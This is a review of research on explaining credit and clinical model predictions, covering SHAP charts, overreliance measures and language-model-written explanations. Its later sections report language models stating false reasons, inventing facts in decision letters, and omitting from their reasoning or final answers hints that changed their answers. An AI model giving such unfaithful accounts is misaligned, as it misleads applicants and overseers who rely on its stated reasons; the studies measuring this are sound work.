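Studies that compare explanation methods often change the format at the same time. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the two using QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's cancer risk.

They compared SHAP with a simpler method called occlusion, which changes one feature at a time to the value of a healthy 40-year-old and records how far the predicted risk moves. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts, and each person also saw occlusion results as either charts or text. They rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10:

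| | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Overall, people felt they understood occlusion better than SHAP. But when the formats were compared separately, only the occlusion text was rated clearly higher than the SHAP chart. Members of the public rated the text about one point higher than a chart of the same occlusion results, while the medical students rated the two about equally. For the public, at least, much of the apparent advantage of occlusion, the simpler method, came from presenting it as text.

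The pattern for trust was less clear. The public trusted the occlusion text more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues did not include a text version of SHAP because they saw no way to put it into simple words without misrepresenting it. Their study therefore can't show how SHAP would do as text, the format the public preferred.

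Even when people felt they understood the explanations, they often didn't know what the numbers measured. When participants had to choose the correct definition from four options, their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two methods. Only the medical students' answers about occlusion were reliably better than guessing, and even they had only about a 39% chance of being right. Most participants could still name the most important feature.

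Readers could easily misread the numbers for one of the example patients. The predicted cancer risk was 31.9%, and the text reported that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". This means 30.8 percentage points, so the risk without the symptom would be about 1%. A reader who took it as a relative increase would put that risk at about 24%. The increases listed for five features add up to 110.6 points, far more than the total risk. Occlusion counts joint effects repeatedly, so for Model A it would give each input the full output of 1.

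Clinicians did much better in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026). Thirty doctors, nurses and other clinicians interpreted SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all of them preferred the display with SHAP values. The results may differ from Rago and colleagues' because the clinicians only had to read which findings raised or lowered a score, which is easier than explaining what a SHAP value is. Most of Rago and colleagues' participants could also find the top feature.

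A few words on the screen can help people understand a chart. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked the bars and colours of a SHAP chart, but several didn't understand the axis labels until someone briefly explained them. Staff suggested adding the normal range for each measurement. A lender could similarly label a bar "points above the average applicant" and show the average income next to the applicant's.

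Preferences for text or charts also depend on the audience. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts discussing what the GDPR requires found a SHAP plot confusing, and one said they usually understood written text better than plots. Another participant thought a customer could use the plot to contest a decision even without understanding it, because it would show where to ask questions. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, 206 clinicians compared a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap that tracked SHAP values over several hours, and rated the heatmap most useful.

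Adding text to a chart can make people more willing to accept advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 doctors made decisions about blood products before surgery. They accepted the system's advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when they saw only the result or the result with SHAP. The clinical explanation also added information, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of format. Greater acceptance is also an improvement only when the advice is right. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 62.5% of 128 people reported better understanding, more trust or both after a language model explained charts to them, but these were their own impressions.

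### Scores near the cut-off and bars without a fixed scale

Explanations may be hardest to read for borderline cases. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 people with data science experience either LIME or SHAP explanations of a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. The researchers hid the feature names because people in a trial had relied on what they already knew about things like crime rates instead of reading the charts.

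People who used SHAP averaged 8.18 on questions about a home that the model classified with high confidence, and 5.55 on questions about a home near the boundary between classes. People who used LIME averaged 5.42 and 6.0, which isn't a significant difference. SHAP may be harder to use near a boundary because the reader has to weigh bars that nearly cancel out. But the test used only one home of each kind, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

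This could matter in lending, where officers may spend the most time on borderline applications. If a lender refuses anyone above 20%, the officer needs to see that an applicant at 23% is only three percentage points from approval.

The study also found that the SHAP software stretched the bars to fill the plot, so a feature with a tiny effect could have a long bar. A loan officer could see bars of the same length for an applicant whose largest attribution is 9 points and another whose largest is 0.9. Eight SHAP users said that the changing scale had misled them and that finding the real contributions took extra time. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales. These would make small contributions hard to see, but that would fairly reflect their importance.

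### How people overrate their understanding

In psychology, the "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion, with 40 people taking part under supervision and 107 online.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's predicted risk of default for each. Red and blue shading showed how each of seven features had raised or lowered the prediction, and pointing at a cell revealed the number. They could load more requests or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

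At each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the exact effects and possible interactions.

| Stage | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not tested | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
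| After describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on new requests | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the eight-question test, the supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

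Writing an explanation lowered the ratings in the supervised group but did not significantly lower them in the online group. The supervised participants spent longer on the explanation, averaging 10.9 minutes compared with 6.7. Asking officers to explain a model in their own words may therefore work only if they make a serious effort.

Interactions between features were one source of false confidence. Six supervised participants, who talked through their reasoning as they worked, all realised that features interacted but often misjudged how much this mattered. Some built rules from a few odd cases, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part.

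The study had no comparison group that took the same test without explanations. People may lower their ratings after any poor test result, so it is unclear how much of the illusion came from SHAP. But other studies also find that people judge their own understanding poorly. In the survey by Kaufman and colleagues, felt and actual comprehension had a correlation of only 0.33. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 people to compare the two homes. Fifteen found the one near the boundary easier, but none of them answered the questions about it correctly.

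A bank could use this procedure in training by giving officers a short test and showing them the answers. Most participants in Chromik and colleagues' study agreed that the process had helped them judge their own understanding.

### The order in which people see cases

An officer's first few cases might shape how they treat the rest. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw early mistakes underestimated it.

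Their own two experiments, with 713 people in total, found much smaller effects. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box marking where an image classifier had supposedly found a face, and they either confirmed the box or moved it to the right place. In the first experiment, everyone saw 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. For one group, it was right in 80% of the first half and 40% of the second, and another group saw the reverse.

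Order had a small effect on how much people agreed with the box, but no detectable effect on how accurate or trustworthy they thought the classifier was. In the second experiment, the researchers changed the order across two sessions instead of within one, and agreement didn't change significantly. People corrected the boxes well in both experiments.

Anyone can see whether a box surrounds a face, even in a blurred photograph, but a loan officer may not learn for years whether a prediction was right. A model's good or bad start could therefore have a more lasting effect on the loan officer. These experiments changed the order of the cases, so they provide no evidence on whether the order of the bars within a chart matters.

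### Length and precision

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which larger explanations slowed them down and made them less satisfied. This seems to conflict with the bar exam experiment, where more information made people more satisfied. The results may differ because people in the bar exam experiment didn't have to work through the additional details.

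Structuring an explanation can make it faster to read. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. Compared with no explanation, structured explanations added less than half as much time as unstructured ones, and the two raised trust by similar amounts. Users were less satisfied when structured explanations appeared only some of the time than when they always appeared.

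A counterfactual can also vary in precision, giving either a single point ("with an income of €32,000, the model would have approved you") or an interval ("with an income between €32,000 and €45,000"). In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), only intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model and increased their reliance on it, compared with no explanation. Single points had effects in the same direction, but these weren't significant, so the study doesn't firmly establish that intervals are better. The effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid important features from the participants.

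Many people hardly read explanations, even well-designed ones. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often spent very little time on the explanations, which were shown as highlighted data, bar charts and full text. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people did look at the explanations and said they valued them, but the explanations didn't significantly change how often they accepted the system's advice or how confident they felt. The paper suggests that giving any reason at all may raise trust. Similarly, participants in *When AI Persuades* (2026) who said they had relied on the explanation trusted misleading explanations almost as much as honest ones.

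### Interactive displays

Interactive explanations let people choose what to look at, and people tend to like this. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that trust ratings in a loan-approval experiment averaged 4.22 with interactive explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 2.98 with none. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people tried interactive explanations of image classifiers. They gained more control and found relevant information faster, but some of the controls overwhelmed them.

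Giving people more control over an explanation can also make them too confident. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero had 17 clinicians assess patients' sepsis risk with two interfaces. One showed a fixed summary of the important features with a written interpretation, and the other let clinicians explore the model in several ways.

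The fixed summary was faster and less tiring to use than the interactive version, and scored 85.9 out of 100 for usability, compared with 71.3. Accuracy was about the same with both, but after seeing the AI's advice, clinicians using the interactive version became more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. Among clinicians with less experience of intensive care, the rate of resisting a wrong recommendation was also lower with the interactive version, at 20% compared with 50% (two people out of ten compared with five). Among experienced clinicians, it was 86% with both.

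With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the interfaces also differed in content. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend starting with a simple summary and letting people open the interactive tools when they need them. Kaufman and colleagues found that adding what-if curves that appeared on demand made bias less noticeable, which also suggests some caution.

### People who cannot see the chart

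Most of these displays are of little use to people who can't see them. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations with users and found that only one included people who reported a visual impairment. Only three considered accessibility, mostly by choosing colours that colour-blind people can tell apart.

A screen reader can read a table aloud, but it can't convey the shape of a force plot unless someone has written a description. In an early trial, Peixoto and colleagues found that people who don't use visual displays understood simplified explanations more easily than detailed ones. A lender that must give every refused applicant an explanation they can understand will therefore need a text version as well as a chart.

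## Explanations written by language models

A lender that needs written explanations can produce them with a language model, a program that writes text in response to instructions, in two ways. The lender can keep its ordinary credit model, compute SHAP values and have the language model turn them into a letter. Or it can have the language model assess the application, and then prompt it to explain the assessment.

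Letters that a language model writes from SHAP values can get a sign or a number wrong, or add a cause that the values don't include. Anyone who has the SHAP values can find most of these errors. When a language model explains its own answer, the stated reason may have had no influence on that answer, and there is no table of attributions to check it against.

### Putting attributions into prose

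Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write letters to 100 people whom a model trained on the German Credit data rated as bad risks. Each prompt included the applicant's details, typical values for accepted applicants, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The researchers then checked how often the letters gave the right direction, rank and value for a feature:

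| Language model | Direction of effect | Rank | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 72.3% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 70.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 74.0% | 96.1% |

Each letter covers three features, so even the best score for direction means about six errors in 100 letters. A perfect score would show only that the letters agreed with the SHAP values. Models A and B from earlier have identical SHAP values, so their applicants could get identical letters.

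Across this and three other datasets, in 86% of the errors in direction, the language model described a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German Credit model, for example, a credit history labelled "critical" lowered the predicted risk, as did having no checking account. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. An officer who saw these effects in a chart might suspect a fault in the data, but the letter gives a sensible-sounding explanation instead, so the officer sees no reason to question it.

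The language models invented facts in some letters. In one dataset, a predicted 10% risk of failing was enough to send a student to remedial classes. In a third of these cases, the top three features all pushed the prediction towards passing, so the language model had no obvious reason to give for the decision. Two of the models then told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". In a dataset on employees, GPT-4o mini told people who had received outside job offers that they had received few.

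These errors can affect some groups more than others. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience. As a result, the letters correctly described whether the most important feature counted for or against the person for 70% of men but only 37% of women.

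Other differences came from telling the language model a person's race or sex. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote letters about law school admission, it added a note that race and gender had played no role to 38% of the letters for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. The letters were limited to 250 words, and those with the note covered fewer of the applicant's other features. Leaving race out of the prompt almost eliminated the notes, but it could not prevent errors triggered by values such as years of experience.

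### Checking the text afterwards

Careful instructions may not stop a language model from misstating the reasons for a prediction. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a language model the four main reasons for a credit prediction, with their signs, and told it to write two or three sentences without numbers. In the one case they audited, the text reversed three of the four signs. The language model, Phi-2, is also tiny by current standards, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

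Pratama and Tseng link the failure partly to unstable attributions, because the sign for income was positive in about half the cases and negative in the rest. But the sign should vary like this even when SHAP works perfectly, because SHAP compares each applicant's income with the average. A language model that has learned to treat income as good for borrowers may get the sign wrong for applicants with below-average incomes.

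A lender can check each letter before sending it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts the rank, sign and value that a text implies for each feature and compares them with the SHAP table. Another component gives feedback with the correct figures. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a language model for a similar extraction. They checked its output for 100 texts by hand and found no mistakes in 94.

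This kind of check can miss an invented cause. Suppose a letter states that a 48-month loan counted against the applicant, and adds that people who want long loans tend to plan badly. The rank, sign and value are correct, but neither the credit model nor SHAP provided evidence about planning. A fixed template with blanks for the features and figures would avoid this problem, but it would be duller to read.

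### Prose compared with charts

People tend to prefer prose explanations to raw attributions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which 93% of general users found stories based on SHAP values more convincing than the SHAP output alone. The stories also greatly improved users' measured understanding of the model's reasoning, but did not affect whether users agreed with the model's decisions.

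*Can AI Help Explain AI?* compared seven charts with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and of their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The ratings rose most among people with the least experience using explanation tools.

However, the text also described the charts' benefits. The researchers had told the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy and to end with how the chart helps real users. For example, participants who saw a heatmap of a faulty circuit board also read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Claims like this may explain some of the extra trust.

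Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether prose adds anything for a reader who already has the SHAP values. Their readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results may not apply to people. The readers judged how far off each of 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use had been. They did this without any text, with text about that forecast, or with text about a different week:

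| Text shown with the SHAP values | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The right text raised confidence significantly, the wrong text raised it by an amount just short of significance, and the two did not differ significantly. This suggests that much of the small increase came from the mere presence of text.

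In another test, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the input data so that the forecasts were unreliable. Readers noticed this in 30% of cases without text and in 15% with it. The text correctly reported the SHAP values for the corrupted inputs, but it made the forecasts look reasonable. With sound data, the text increased the share of forecasts that readers correctly judged reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. The text therefore seems to have made readers more likely to answer "reliable" in general, without helping them tell good forecasts from bad ones.

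### Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models explain their own answers, starting from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

Suppose a language model refuses a loan to a 28-year-old tenant who has missed two payments. An observer sees the application and the model's decision, then predicts its decision for a 35-year-old homeowner whose application is otherwise the same. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. If the missed payments were decisive and the observer learns this from the explanation, the observer should predict another refusal.

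Mayne and colleagues applied this test to 18 language models, using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on topics including income, heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For most topics, the second question in each pair described a real case that differed from the first in at most two features. The observers were five language models, four of them also among the 18 tested, rather than people as in earlier studies of forward simulation.

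They report the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of the 27.5 points by which it could have risen, so the gain is 34.7%. The table shows some of the results. An explanation counts as highly misleading if it led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

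| Model giving the explanation | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models had the lowest gains, but beyond a modest size, gain did not clearly rise or fall with model size. The gain also varied by topic, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. On moral dilemmas, explanations from some small models made the observers' predictions worse.

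GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation when it had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving the car so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would avoid intervening because the same number of people would die either way. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would not.

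### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could help an observer without revealing anything about how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example). In all five model families, the model's own explanations helped more, with gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own reasons that an outsider lacks.

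In the same comparison, little of the gain depended on such access. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Across the families, explanations from other models produced 88% to 95% of the full gain. Different language models may weigh features in similar ways, so one can often explain another's answer correctly. Another model's explanations may also help simply by correcting a bias in the observers.

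Without an explanation, the observers wrongly expected a small change in the question to change the answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the observer. With an explanation, they made this error in 12% to 20% of those cases. Even a vague explanation could reduce this error if it made the original answer sound firm.

The two strongest observers, which were already better at guessing what the model would do, also gained only about 5 percentage points of accuracy from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. No people took part, so a loan officer might gain more or less than any of these observers.

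### Reasons that the explanation leaves out

Another kind of test adds a cue that could influence a model's answer and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this approach to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

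Newer reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which could in principle reveal more about how they reach their answers. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

Young repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged that the hint had mattered, and a second procedure that first searched for telltale words:

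| The hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question marks this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

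According to the judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far above the 39% in the earlier study, partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A search for the word "professor" would count reasoning that notes the professor's opinion, works through the problem and arrives at the professor's answer. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which is a stricter test. This probably explains why the two figures for the professor hint are so far apart.

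Applicants are also more likely to see the final answer than the reasoning behind it. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a final answer may also omit the hint because it summarises the reasoning. Either way, a lender that gave applicants only the final answer would usually omit the factor that changed that answer.

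### Why both findings can be true

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers even if it leaves out something that influenced those answers. Suppose a language model refuses loan applicants only if they have missed payments and their file contains a branch manager's note saying "looks risky". It refuses an applicant with both, and its explanation mentions only the missed payments. An observer learns that missed payments matter, and so can better predict the model's decisions about similar applicants.

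If both files in the prediction test contain the note, the observer will predict correctly and the explanation will pass without revealing the note's effect. A hint test compares the model's answers with and without the note. For this applicant, adding the note changes the answer from approval to refusal, and the explanation doesn't mention the note, so it would fail the hint test.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. A gain of 35% means that observers still made about two thirds of the errors they had made without the explanation. Some of those errors are unavoidable, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen 3 32B, however, Mayne and colleagues estimated that observers who knew its usual answers perfectly would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, more than twice the actual figure. Many of the avoidable errors could therefore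 be due to reasons that the explanations didn't mention.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are becoming useless because hints change the answers of stronger models less and less often, which leaves nothing to explain. Young's results suggest that this hasn't happened yet for downloadable models, since the hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1, one of the most accurate models in the study, was also among the easiest to influence.

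A lender can use the prediction test to check whether explanations are informative on average, and a hint test to check whether they reveal a particular influence. If the lender suspects that managers' notes affect the decisions, it can also remove the notes and run the same applications again, which works even if the model's explanations never mention the notes.

### What fluent explanations do to readers

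Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults had high incomes. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the prediction significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. An unplanned analysis suggested that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones.

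More forceful writing did not make people follow the predictions more. With the extremely persuasive explanations, agreement seemed to fall back, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing, and people took longer to decide. The three styles were similar in length, so length is unlikely to explain the differences. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people who saw a language model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy.

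Readers may not notice when a well-written explanation is wrong. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a master's thesis, had eight people rate explanations for classifying posts as hate speech or not. When the classification was wrong, their trust was still 96% to 98% as high as when it was right. Their ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation with the thesis's own measure of it. But that measure used words that human annotators had marked as reasons, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility. Eight people are also too few to establish much.

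Fluent explanations can still improve decisions in some tasks. In 2026, Cohen, Feng and Bloch reported three experiments on what they call the Persuasion Paradox, in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without consistently making them more accurate. The experiments used visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, and logic problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

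On the visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, compared with seeing the AI's answer alone. They also made people much less likely to recover from the AI's mistakes. People did significantly better when they saw the AI's predicted probabilities instead, or when the system left uncertain cases to them. On the logic problems, the explanations led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from mistakes, outperforming explanations written by experts.

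Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of thinking each task requires. A logic problem is already in words, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the problem's text. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate phrases such as "the shapes rotate" back into a picture, and may find it easier to accept the answer without checking it.

Explanations of logic problems can also help without being faithful, because a valid argument shows that the answer is correct even if the language model reached it in some other way. Explanations of lending decisions may be more like those of the visual puzzles, since a loan officer can check whether an applicant missed three payments, but no argument can prove that the applicant will default.

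## How trust, reliance and decision quality are measured, and what pooled studies find

No explanation can prove that a loan applicant will default, so to find out whether explanations improve lending decisions, researchers have to compare the decisions with outcomes. They usually run experiments on past cases, whose outcomes they already know.

### Deciding twice

In the usual experiment, a person decides on a case alone, sees the model's advice with or without an explanation, and then decides again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design.

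Without the first decision, researchers can't tell what the advice changed. If an officer would have refused an application anyway and the model also recommends refusal, the final refusal shows nothing about reliance. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, reliance shows only when the person and the model disagree at first. If one of them is right, there are four possible results:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Name of the result |
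|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

Asking people for their own answer before they see the model's can change their behaviour. In the apartment-price experiments, the harm from showing the formula was no longer significant when people gave their own estimate first. Results from this design may not apply to an officer who sees the application and the score together.

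### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust, but they are a poor guide to how people use explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores were more likely to follow an AI's advice, but their scores correlated only weakly with how often they used its explanations in their decisions (r = 0.26, or about 7% of the variation). People who checked the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A lender that tried to maximise trust scores might therefore discourage its most careful officers.

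Researchers measure behaviour in several ways:

- Agreement is the share of all final decisions that match the advice.
- The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice.
- The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow.
- The underreliance rate is the share of right advice that people reject.
- Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. The most demanding comparison is with the person alone or the model alone, whichever is more accurate.

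The overreliance rate includes cases in which the person and the model made the same mistake independently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that leave these cases out:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where only the advice was right

relative self-reliance = refusals to switch to wrong advice / cases where only the person was right

Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Reducing overreliance is a misleading goal on its own, because an explanation that made people reject all advice would eliminate it.

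### One hundred loan applications

Suppose an officer reviews 100 past applications and approves or refuses each one. Alone, the officer gets 60 right and the model gets 70. Both are right on 40, only the officer is right on 20, only the model is right on 30, and both are wrong on 10.

The officer then sees the model's advice and keeps every decision that matches it. Without explanations, the officer switches to the model's answer in 12 of the 30 cases where it is right and 4 of the 20 where it is wrong. With explanations, the officer finds the model more convincing and switches in 18 of the 30 cases where it is right and 10 of the 20 where it is wrong.

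| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 66% | 78% |
| Switch rate | 32% | 56% |
| Overreliance rate | 47% | 67% |
| Underreliance rate | 26% | 17% |
| Relative AI reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Joint accuracy | 68% | 68% |

The explanations led to six more good switches and six more bad ones, so accuracy stayed the same. They would look like a success in a study that reported only agreement and a failure in one that reported only overreliance. In both conditions, the officer did better than when working alone but worse than the model.

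In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o's neutral explanations raised people's agreement with the AI but not their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although their confidence rose over the three stages. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so people would have done much better by always accepting its answer. The reported statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants, and they always saw the explanation after they had already answered twice.

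### Following advice too often, or in the wrong cases

The overreliance rate is calculated with hindsight. If a model is right 90% of the time and an application has nothing odd about it, an officer who follows the model has made a sensible choice, even if the model turns out to be wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal reasoner who knows, from all the information in each case, how likely the person and the model are to be right. They divide the difference in performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the model's advice too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

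In the example, suppose the ideal reasoner can always tell who is right and so gets 90 applications right, although a real file would rarely contain enough information for that. With advice only, the officer switched 16 times. Had every switch been to a right answer, the officer would have got 76 right. With explanations, the officer switched 28 times, and the best possible score for that many switches was 88.

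| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 68 | 68 |
| Lost by following the advice too rarely | 14 | 2 |
| Lost by following it in the wrong cases | 8 | 20 |

The explanations almost cured the officer's tendency to ignore the model, but they made the officer worse at choosing when to listen to it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations hadn't significantly improved accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people follow the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than the ideal reasoner would, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning people to trust the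 AI less would therefore have improved their performance little, unless the warning also helped them recognise those questions.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much an explanation could improve a decision. They consider an ideal reasoner who knows how often each combination of information occurs with each outcome, and who always chooses the action with the best expected payoff.

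An explanation method calculates its output from the features and the model's prediction. A reasoner who has both gains nothing from the result:

best payoff with features, prediction and explanation = best payoff with features and prediction

The proof is that anyone with the features and the prediction can calculate the explanation, so being given it can't raise the best payoff. The explanation can't lower the best payoff either, because anyone who has it can ignore it. Similarly, the prediction is useless to an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs, since they could calculate it themselves.

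Someone who knows the length and width of a room can work out its area, but being told the area saves them the multiplication. A SHAP chart could help a loan officer in the same way, without adding new information, because no officer knows exactly how income, arrears and employment combine to predict default. Explanations can therefore improve decisions only to the extent that people fail to make the best use of the information they already have. For example, an officer may overlook something in the file, or judge the risk correctly and still make a poor choice.

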